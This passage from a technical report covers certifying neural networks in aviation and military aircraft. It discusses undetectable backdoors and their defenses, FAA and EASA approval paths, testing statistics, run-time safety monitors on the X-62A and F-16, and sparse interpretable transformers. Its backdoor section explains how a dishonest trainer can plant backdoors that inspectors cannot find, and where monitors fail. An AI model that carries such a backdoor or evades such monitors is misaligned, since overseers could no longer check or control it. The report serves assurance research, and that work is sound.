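Part of the argument comes from work on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger, and may alter the function so that it behaves differently on the trigger and very few other inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. A defender with unlimited computing time can usually win if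 the attacker altered the function on few enough inputs. If certain strong forms of cryptography are possible, no efficient defender can win reliably against arbitrary programs of moderate size.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can leave a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For networks in general, the paper proves only that an inspector who can run the network but not see its weights will miss the backdoor.

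Replaying the training would not expose the backdoor in those two simple kinds of network, because the trainer runs the declared procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers instead. They expect this to help when the trainer provides only computing power, but the problem is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

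Both results show that a hostile author can defeat inspection if allowed to submit anything from a broad enough class. They don't rule out reviewing a network that its developer built to be reviewed. Rice's theorem sets a comparable limit for ordinary programs, and certifiers deal with it by requiring developers to submit code that reviewers can analyse. Restricting the form can also help against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues show that for decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check for a backdoor in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

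How a backdoor gets into a network also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker has no lasting secret. This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko does not claim that it reveals whether a backdoor exists.

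Sometimes a user can avoid the effects of a fault without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two answers, 57 + 25 = 82. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. They prove that related methods work against backdoors in learned models, but only when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear ones.

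Cofer's 2023 proposal for aircraft similarly distinguishes simple networks from complex ones. He thought a simple network with a few numerical inputs, each within a known range, could eventually qualify even for level A. Its developer would have to show that it has no unintended behaviour, by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He did not expect complex networks to meet that standard yet.

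## Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network: approval without reading the weights

Collins Aerospace, the avionics maker where Cofer works, wanted to find out how the FAA would approve a neural network, so it picked a small one with the low-risk job of recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed that evidence about the network's design, training data and performance could show that it meets the regulations, without anyone having to explain its weights.

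An airliner usually burns less fuel in the thin air high up, but a heavy one cannot climb as far and the wind may favour a lower altitude, so the best altitude changes during the flight. Bezzecchi, Cofer and colleagues report that Collins used a compact network to recommend this altitude, a function called Recommended Cruise Level, in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the network added no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself".

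The older algorithm makes the network easier to check, because Collins could presumably run the algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for as many test cases as it wanted, much as researchers could compare the collision-avoidance networks with a table. A developer whose network recognises runways has no such algorithm to check it against.

### Why level D

The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so Collins and the FAA assigned the function to level D, the level for software whose failure would have only a minor effect. Level D also exempts the function from most of the DO-178C objectives that a neural network cannot meet, because the standard requires low-level requirements and structural coverage only at level C and above.

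*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows how much harder level C is by going through each DO-178C objective for a network that classifies runway signs. It concludes that tracing the network's low-level requirements is impractical and that there is no relevant measure of how well tests cover them. Structural coverage of the network is outside its scope. The Collins project mostly did not have to face these problems.

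### What the FAA agreed to

When existing guidance does not settle a question, the FAA and the applicant can record their solution in an issue paper. Collins started the process with a white paper that described the network's design, the conditions in which it should operate, the datasets and how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure. The white paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the other criteria for the advisory function.

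Ford says the work with the FAA took more than a year. It produced an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment). The network was only one component of a larger program, but this did not relax the usual level D requirements for it.

The issue paper covers how to show compliance for one function at one assurance level. It does not establish that neural networks in general are safe, and a company with a different network would have to reach its own agreement. Equipment that meets a technical standard order also needs a separate approval before anyone can install it in an aircraft.

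The network does not appear to be in service. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries it, and Collins does not seem to have announced one since.

### Learning assurance

The FAA started with a real product, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues. The network must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise (work on inputs outside its training data), and cope with noise and unusual conditions.

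Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, which goes down from system requirements to code and up again through tests of larger and larger parts. Training adds a second V, so the drawing becomes a W. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Write the network's requirements and define its operating domain, the conditions in which it must work.
2. Collect and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
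3. Train several versions and use the validation set to choose one.
4. Freeze the chosen network and measure its performance on the test set.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Check it again on that computer, and then in the complete system.

The last check is necessary because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently from the one used for training. EASA and the company Daedalean (2021), which develops neural networks for aircraft, treat it as a fundamental requirement that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not invalidate any performance guarantee. A frozen network cannot learn in flight, so the same input always gives the same output.

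Developers commonly define the operating domain by taking the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allowing every combination. If the data include 40°C at sea level and −57°C at 40,000 feet, the domain also includes 40°C at 40,000 feet, which never happens. A verifier may then report a fault that no aircraft could encounter. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* proposes using the convex hull instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. In this example, the hull would exclude 40°C at 40,000 feet.

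The data must cover the domain and have correct labels, and they should be representative. Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, warns that too many examples from one part of the domain can shift the whole model. If most of the examples came from lightly loaded aircraft, a network could do well on average while giving poor advice for heavy ones.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a number that limits how much worse the network may do on new inputs. A simple one comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. If testers draw *n* new cases at random from the conditions of actual use, then with 95% confidence

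true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(1.5/*n*).

With 10,000 cases and a measured error rate of 1%, the second term is about 1.2%, so the true error rate is at most about 2.2%. This bound limits how often the network is wrong, but it doesn't show which inputs the network gets wrong or how large the errors are.

Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, replaces the statistics with proof. The method, developed at Collins, divides the input space into regions and uses abstract interpretation to try to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each one. For example, if the right altitude in a region is always between 36,000 and 36,200 feet, and the tool proves that the network's answer is between 35,900 and 36,300, the error is at most 300 feet. If a proof fails, engineers generate more data in that region and try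 again with smaller regions. Clavière intends the method for networks with few inputs, each within known limits, which may well include the cruise-altitude network but excludes networks that analyse camera images.

### What replaces the review of code

The parts of learning assurance do not correspond exactly to the objectives for ordinary code. The closest matches are roughly these:

| Objective for ordinary code | Closest part of learning assurance | How well it works as a substitute |
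|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | Requirements for the data | Weakly, because each example gives the answer for only one input |
| Traceability from requirements to code | Record of the data and training behind each version | Shows where the weights came from but not what they do |
| Code that reviewers can understand | Explanations of how outputs relate to inputs | Partly, and EASA expects extra safety measures where explanations fall short |
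| Structural coverage | Data that cover the operating domain | Can reveal missing cases but not hidden behaviour |
| Tests with normal and abnormal inputs | Tests on separate data, including noisy and unusual inputs | Well |
| Object code that matches the source code | Comparison of the installed network with the trained one | Well |
| No code without a requirement behind it | None | – |

The last objective guards against unintended functions. Collins Aerospace (2023) listed as an open question how to show that training has not introduced any. Good results on test data don't show this, because an unintended behaviour may appear only on inputs that the testers did not try. Clavière's method comes closest to showing it, because if the error is provably small everywhere in the operating domain, the network cannot give a seriously wrong answer there.

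### Evidence about the process or the finished network

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the standard as a development process centred on learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers make a network and does not focus enough on the network they install.

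A component's requirements come from the system around it, so they are the same whether someone programs the component or trains it. Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, therefore thinks the way to verify them should not depend on that choice either. The FAA has described six characteristics that it wants developers to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. The examples in the table are illustrations, not Collins's actual requirements.

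| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data | Average difference from the older algorithm |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operating domain | Its advice for a weight above the aircraft's maximum |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Likely error on future flights |
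| Level of confidence | Statistical measure of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the error is below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Effect of a small error in the measured wind |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether heavy aircraft in warm air are included |

This definition limits unintended behaviour to what the network does when an input is outside its operating domain. That makes the missing objective much easier to meet, because a short piece of ordinary code can reject such inputs if the domain is a set of numerical limits. But the definition leaves out the hidden behaviour that worries reviewers most. A backdoor triggered by a valid input would count only as an error, and if it were rarely triggered, it would barely affect the error rate.

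The FAA accepts DO-178C, which also relies heavily on process, but that process produces code that reviewers can read. Two teams could follow the same good training process and get networks that behave differently, so the FAA is right to want direct evidence about the finished network.

Reviewers who rely on test results still need evidence about the development process. A test result is misleading if the developers trained the network on the test cases, and reviewers would need the development records to find that out. The two sides also disagree less than the dispute suggests, since the draft standard's process includes tests of the trained network, and the evidence from Collins included its data and training procedure.

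### Rules still in draft

The first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples before delivery, and only for functions that a safety assessment places at level C or lower, which excludes levels A and B. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and example uses are due six months later.

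The first edition also leaves out information security. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) had urged the standards bodies to include it from the start, because their work covered accidental errors but not deliberate ones. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security. A reviewer of nuclear weapon software would consider the omission serious, since a developer could meet every objective on accidental errors and still plant a backdoor.

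EASA has been worried that the standard will arrive too late for the rules that the European Union's AI Act requires it to write. On 10 November 2025 it published its proposal NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

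EASA is updating its guidance faster than its rules. It described the 2024 edition of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. On 3 June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. ED-324/ARP6983 will not cover reinforcement learning until a later edition.

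The FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning yet. Its 2024 roadmap favours existing processes except where they are clearly inadequate, and starts with low-criticality functions. But the FAA's *Technical Discipline* acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

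### How much testing level A would take

Statistics explain why networks are easier to approve at level D than at level A. Suppose a network fails with probability *p* in each flight hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of no failures in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

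Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 300 hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100 hours. Applied to the tolerable failure rates for each assurance level, and to Rushby's example fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the rule gives these figures:

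| Level | Tolerable failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the level A test would take 4.7 billion hours. If the developers retrain the network to correct the fault, the weights change and the count restarts from zero.

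Computer tests are much faster than flights. At a million cases per second, a network could work through 3 billion cases in 50 minutes. But the number of cases equivalent to one flight hour depends on how the network is used. If it gives an answer every second, and any wrong answer could destroy the aircraft, each hour contains 3,600 chances to fail, so testers would need 3 × 3,600 × 1 billion, or about 11 trillion, cases. If the network matters only in an emergency that occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, it could be allowed to fail in one emergency per million, and 3 million simulated emergencies would be enough.

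The harder problem is to get cases that are independent, representative and have known answers. A million consecutive video frames from one landing are nearly the same case repeated. The tests also do not measure how the network performs in conditions they leave out. If 1% of flight hours involve such conditions and the network always fails in them, it fails in at least 1% of flight hours, even if it passed a billion tests in other conditions.

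Developers can also invalidate the result by using the test cases to choose a network. Suppose they train 100 networks that each fail on 0.5% of cases, and the networks fail independently. The chance that any one network passes 1,000 tests is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is nearly half. If the developers deliver that one, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%, when it is 0.5%. Only the development records would show that the other 99 existed.

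Ordinary software cannot pass a 3-billion-hour test either, but its level A approval rests mainly on code review. A network too complex for proof has little such evidence, so its approval depends much more on tests, which are far too weak for level A. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) proposes closed-loop verification for collision-avoidance networks instead of relying on simulation.

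### An argument for a level A network

The FAA and NASA are considering a more flexible basis for approval, called the Overarching Properties. It replaces a fixed list of objectives with three claims that a developer must support:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is what the users and the aircraft's safety need.
- Correctness: the product behaves that way in all foreseeable operating conditions.
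- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond what that behaviour requires has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity covers the objective for which learning assurance provides no substitute. The developer does not have to trace every part to a requirement, but must still show convincingly why the extra behaviour is harmless.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the autopilot steers by these estimates. The researchers had earlier built such an argument for a level D function, and assumed level A this time to give the method a harder test.

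The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy. Paul and colleagues link aircraft-level hazards to details of the network, such as its accuracy and training data, and write requirements to limit the harm from unpredictable outputs. A reviewer can then see exactly which claims need evidence, but the evidence is no easier to get. The researchers acknowledge that the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical.

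The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Giving each camera a separate network would reduce the testing needed only if the developer could assume that the networks failed independently. If each failed once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and 3,000 hours of testing for each network would be enough. But snow on the centre line could mislead all three at once, especially if they had learned from the same data. To show by testing alone that they fail together that rarely, the developer would again need 3 billion hours.

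## The X-62A test fighter: a learned pilot behind a checked safety monitor

Tests alone cannot show that a complex network is safe enough for level A. Run-time assurance addresses this limit by putting a small amount of ordinary, checked code between the network and the aircraft's controls. If the network's command would be dangerous, the checked code overrides it. The X-62A, a modified US Air Force F-16, has flown with learned pilots and with an automatic monitor of this kind, although published accounts describe the two in separate tests.

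### Learned pilots in a real fighter

Teams in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme trained software agents to dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one agent from an earlier simulated contest. The agent chose between several learned policies, each for a different part of a fight. One agent beat a human pilot in all five of its simulated fights, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

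AI agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the agents controlled the aircraft's flight path on 21 test flights up to September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024).

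In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said who won.

Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, but does not say whether they did on other flights. Even if they never disconnected the agent on any of the 21 flights, the rule of three would only show that the intervention rate was probably below about one in seven flights. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same agent.

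Kohler does not describe any automatic limits on the agents. The aircraft probably had some, because *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions avoiding "safety trips" in later tests on it. A person has little time to intervene at these speeds. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

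### From Simplex to an industry standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces run-time assurance to the Simplex architecture, a name that Seto and colleagues used in 1998. In 2001 Sha described its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complicated controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and a switch then transfers control to a simple backup.

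Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need to be in the trusted computing base. The complicated controller can be wrong in any way as long as it cannot interfere with those three, so it must run in a separate partition or on a separate computer.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards organisation ASTM in 2021, turns this design into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It adds a fourth checked part, the input manager. ASTM published the first edition in 2017.

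| Part | Job | Example: avoiding the ground | Must be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal conditions | Human or learned pilot | no |
| Input manager | Rejects bad data | Compares readings from several sensors | yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects approaching danger | Compares the predicted path with the terrain | yes |
| Switch | Passes on one set of commands | Selects the pilot or the recovery | yes |
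| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Rolls upright and pulls up | yes |

The checked parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, the function is level A, so its monitor, switch and recovery must all meet level A. Level A is still demanding, but these parts can be short, ordinary programs that reviewers can check like other flight software.

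Developers can also change the complex function without verifying the monitor again. This greatly benefits a programme that keeps retraining its agents, whereas any change to nuclear critical software makes more work for the outside team.

ASTM requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, meaning all the conditions in which a monitor can detect danger and a recovery can deal with it. If a monitor works from 0 to 10,000 metres and the recovery works only above 150 metres, the coverage is 150 to 10,000 metres. The designer must not allow the system to be used outside this coverage. ASTM also advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function.

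The backup can be unchecked too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes designs in which an unchecked program proposes an escape path and a checked monitor tests it. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. ASTM's stricter standard requires a checked recovery function.

### How high the monitor must switch

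The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a safety rule, while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, and its recovery slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The descent takes 100 / 40 = 2.5 seconds to stop. The average speed over that time is 50 metres per second, so the aircraft loses 2.5 × 50 = 125 metres. In general, for a descent rate *v* and a deceleration *a*,

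height lost = *v*² / (2*a*).

The monitor checks the height every 0.1 seconds, and the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks. If the monitor acted only at 125 metres or less, it might read 126 metres at one check and 116 at the next, when recovery would already be impossible. It must therefore act at any reading of 135 metres or less. A reading just above 135 is safe because the next one will still be above 125.

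| Descent rate (m/s) | Height lost in recovery (m) | Fall between checks (m) | Switching height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| 100 | 125 | 10 | 135 |
| 200 | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 300 | 1,125 | 30 | 1,155 |

Doubling the speed quadruples the height lost in the recovery. Real systems need extra margin for sensor errors, uneven ground and the time before the recovery takes full effect. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it falls another 100 metres and the switching height rises from 135 to 235 metres.

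With large margins, the monitor starts to interrupt safe flying. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers of the F-16's system concluded that pilots would not object to an automatic recovery in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, that is 150 metres of height. Without the roll, the monitor in the example could act between 135 and 275 metres, so all the other margins have to fit into 140 metres.

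### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since late 2014, with a human as the unchecked pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began recovering immediately. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the stored terrain profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. In a shallow descent, gravity cancels one of the five, leaving a net upward acceleration of about 39 metres per second squared, close to the figure in the example.

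In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated and may well be too low by now. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. According to the U.S. Air Force, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the system entered service. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560, if the tests were representative.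 The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported in May 2026 that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system.

This is good evidence that a monitor can catch rare, fatal mistakes without identifying their cause. But a human pilot rarely flies at the ground, so the monitor seldom has to act. A learned pilot might trigger it far more often, or reach situations that the monitor's designers did not consider.

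Auto GCAS's designers also ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot in a study thought a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off. The system therefore does nothing during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a sensor it needs has failed. The designers could leave these situations uncovered because a trained person is flying. If a learned pilot were flying instead, ASTM's rule would require the designer to cover each situation or forbid the agent to fly in it.

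### An automatic monitor on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of monitor on the X-62A in September 2024, over five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits. The monitor, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

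Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the monitor intervenes. Suppose β is 1, the pilot commands 4 g and the backup commands 1 g. With *h* = 3, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft receives a command of about 3.9 g. At *h* = 1 the command is 2.9 g, and at *h* = 0 the backup has full control.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two. In another test, Guardrails held the commanded force to at most 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. The mathematical model ruled out such an overshoot, but it treated the aircraft as a point, ignored wind and simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. The excess was harmless here, but the guarantee that holds for the model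 evidently holds only approximately for the aircraft.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network was flying an X-62A towards another aircraft when a safety monitor took evasive action. The network only had to hold a steady altitude, heading and speed, which is much easier than a dogfight.

### Three conditions the monitor depends on

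The monitor needs trustworthy data. Suppose the altimeter in the example reads 50 metres too high. When it shows 135 metres, the aircraft is at 85 and needs 125 to recover. It hits the ground at √(100² − 2 × 40 × 85), or about 57 metres per second, although the monitor and the recovery both worked as designed. A check for impossible values would miss this error because 135 metres is an ordinary height, so the input manager has to compare the altimeter with an independent source. Hobbs and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a failed navigation sensor makes the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

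The monitor must also be able to compute whether the danger is present. It can check a rule like "Stay above 18,700 feet" by comparing two numbers. The monitor for a learned pilot does not need a definition of good dogfighting, and it cannot prevent the agent from losing a fight while flying safely.

Finally, the aircraft must still be able to reach a safe state. Monitors that each have a good recovery can still conflict. For example, the turn that keeps an aircraft out of forbidden airspace might take it into a mountain. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop.

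### Targets and weapons

Target identification often fails the first two conditions. To catch a mistake, the monitor would need its own reliable way to tell whether the aircraft ahead is hostile. Nobody can write that as a condition on radar or camera data, just as nobody can define a runway in pixels. A second network could check the first, but then the monitor would contain weights that nobody can review. If a short, checked program could identify targets reliably, the designers could use it instead of the network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance in that situation, because the monitor would add cost and more parts that can fail.

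Weapon release does not meet the third condition. Before release, the monitor can hold fire, which is usually safe but may not be if the aircraft is protecting people from an attack. After release, no recovery function can bring back an unguided bomb, and a guided weapon that can abort in flight gives the monitor only a little more time. The monitor therefore has to be right at the moment of release, and the right decision usually depends on the target's identity.

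Supporters of the approach do not claim that it makes the network correct. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. The argument is convincing for flight limits, because the designer can list the dangerous outcomes and the monitor can detect each one in time. It is much less convincing for the choice of target, because the monitor may be unable to tell a wrong target from a right one.

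A better reply is that checked code can still limit the damage by blocking weapon release outside an approved area or without a person's consent, much like the consent routine at the start of this report. These conditions are easy to review. They leave fewer occasions when a wrong identification could kill someone, but the identification may still be wrong inside the approved area.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Up to Speed* (2024) reports that US officials promise human oversight whenever weapons are involved. The person who gives consent then has to catch the mistake, but someone who sees only the network's label for the target and has a few seconds to decide can add little independent evidence.

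Other researchers are extending what a monitor can check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a high-level driving command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A military version could reject a plan that leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to return. These checks still cover only properties that a program can calculate, so they do not solve the problem of identifying a target.

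### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force wants more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine reported in 2024 that the Air Force planned to have the first in operation by 2028. Many would fly alongside crewed fighters as "collaborative combat aircraft". Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot on board to disconnect the agent, so safety depends more on automatic monitors and on people elsewhere.

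The X-62A flights left out much of what these aircraft will face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The dogfights are therefore weak evidence on whether a monitor would get trustworthy data in combat, where an enemy may jam or deceive the sensors. The paper also describes the X-62A as too slow and expensive for testing agents for such a large fleet, and presents a simulator for finding the agents' limits faster. DARPA plans to study several aircraft fighting together with incomplete and uncertain information in its next programme.

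Military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria. Hobbs and colleagues cite the December 2014 edition of the US handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which came out three years before ASTM's first standard on run-time assurance and eight years before a learned agent flew the X-62A. Military reviewers could use ASTM's standard as a model for the flight limits, but they would still have to decide what evidence to demand for the choice of a target.

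## Weight-sparse transformers: training a network so that its parts can be read

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the network itself readable by restricting it during training, whereas a safety monitor limits what an unreadable network can do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight carries no signal between parts of the network, so a reader can ignore it.

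Weight-sparse training is the closest thing trained networks have to a language subset, because developers accept a restriction early on to make later analysis easier. Its guarantee is weaker than that of a ban on recursion, which lets a tool calculate how much stack a program needs. A reader of a sparse network has fewer connections to trace, but some of them may still have no purpose that a person can describe.

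### Keeping most weights at zero

The OpenAI models are transformers, like today's much larger language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads from the list and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other layers, called MLP layers, consist of neurons that process each token separately. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary (dense) network connects to thousands of others, while a neuron in the sparse models has a few dozen connections.

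Gao and colleagues start with a dense network. After every training step, they keep the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If the limit were two, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it larger in magnitude than one of the kept weights. The share of weights kept usually falls over the first half of training, reaching about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

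Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Most of the models had eight layers. For the main comparison, they used models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and plotted total sizes on a scale from ten million to a billion.

### Pruning a network down to one task

A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular task by itself. Its nodes are single values inside the network, such as the output of one neuron, and its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them. Pruning means removing nodes until only those needed for the task remain.

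Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, their pruning program learns an on/off switch for every node, reducing both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current text. The target loss is 0.15. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so the target corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

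The researchers then tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when every other node is frozen at its average, and necessary if the network does the task badly when only the circuit is frozen. The circuits passed both tests and were on average about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from a dense model that predicts code equally well.

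### How the network closes a string

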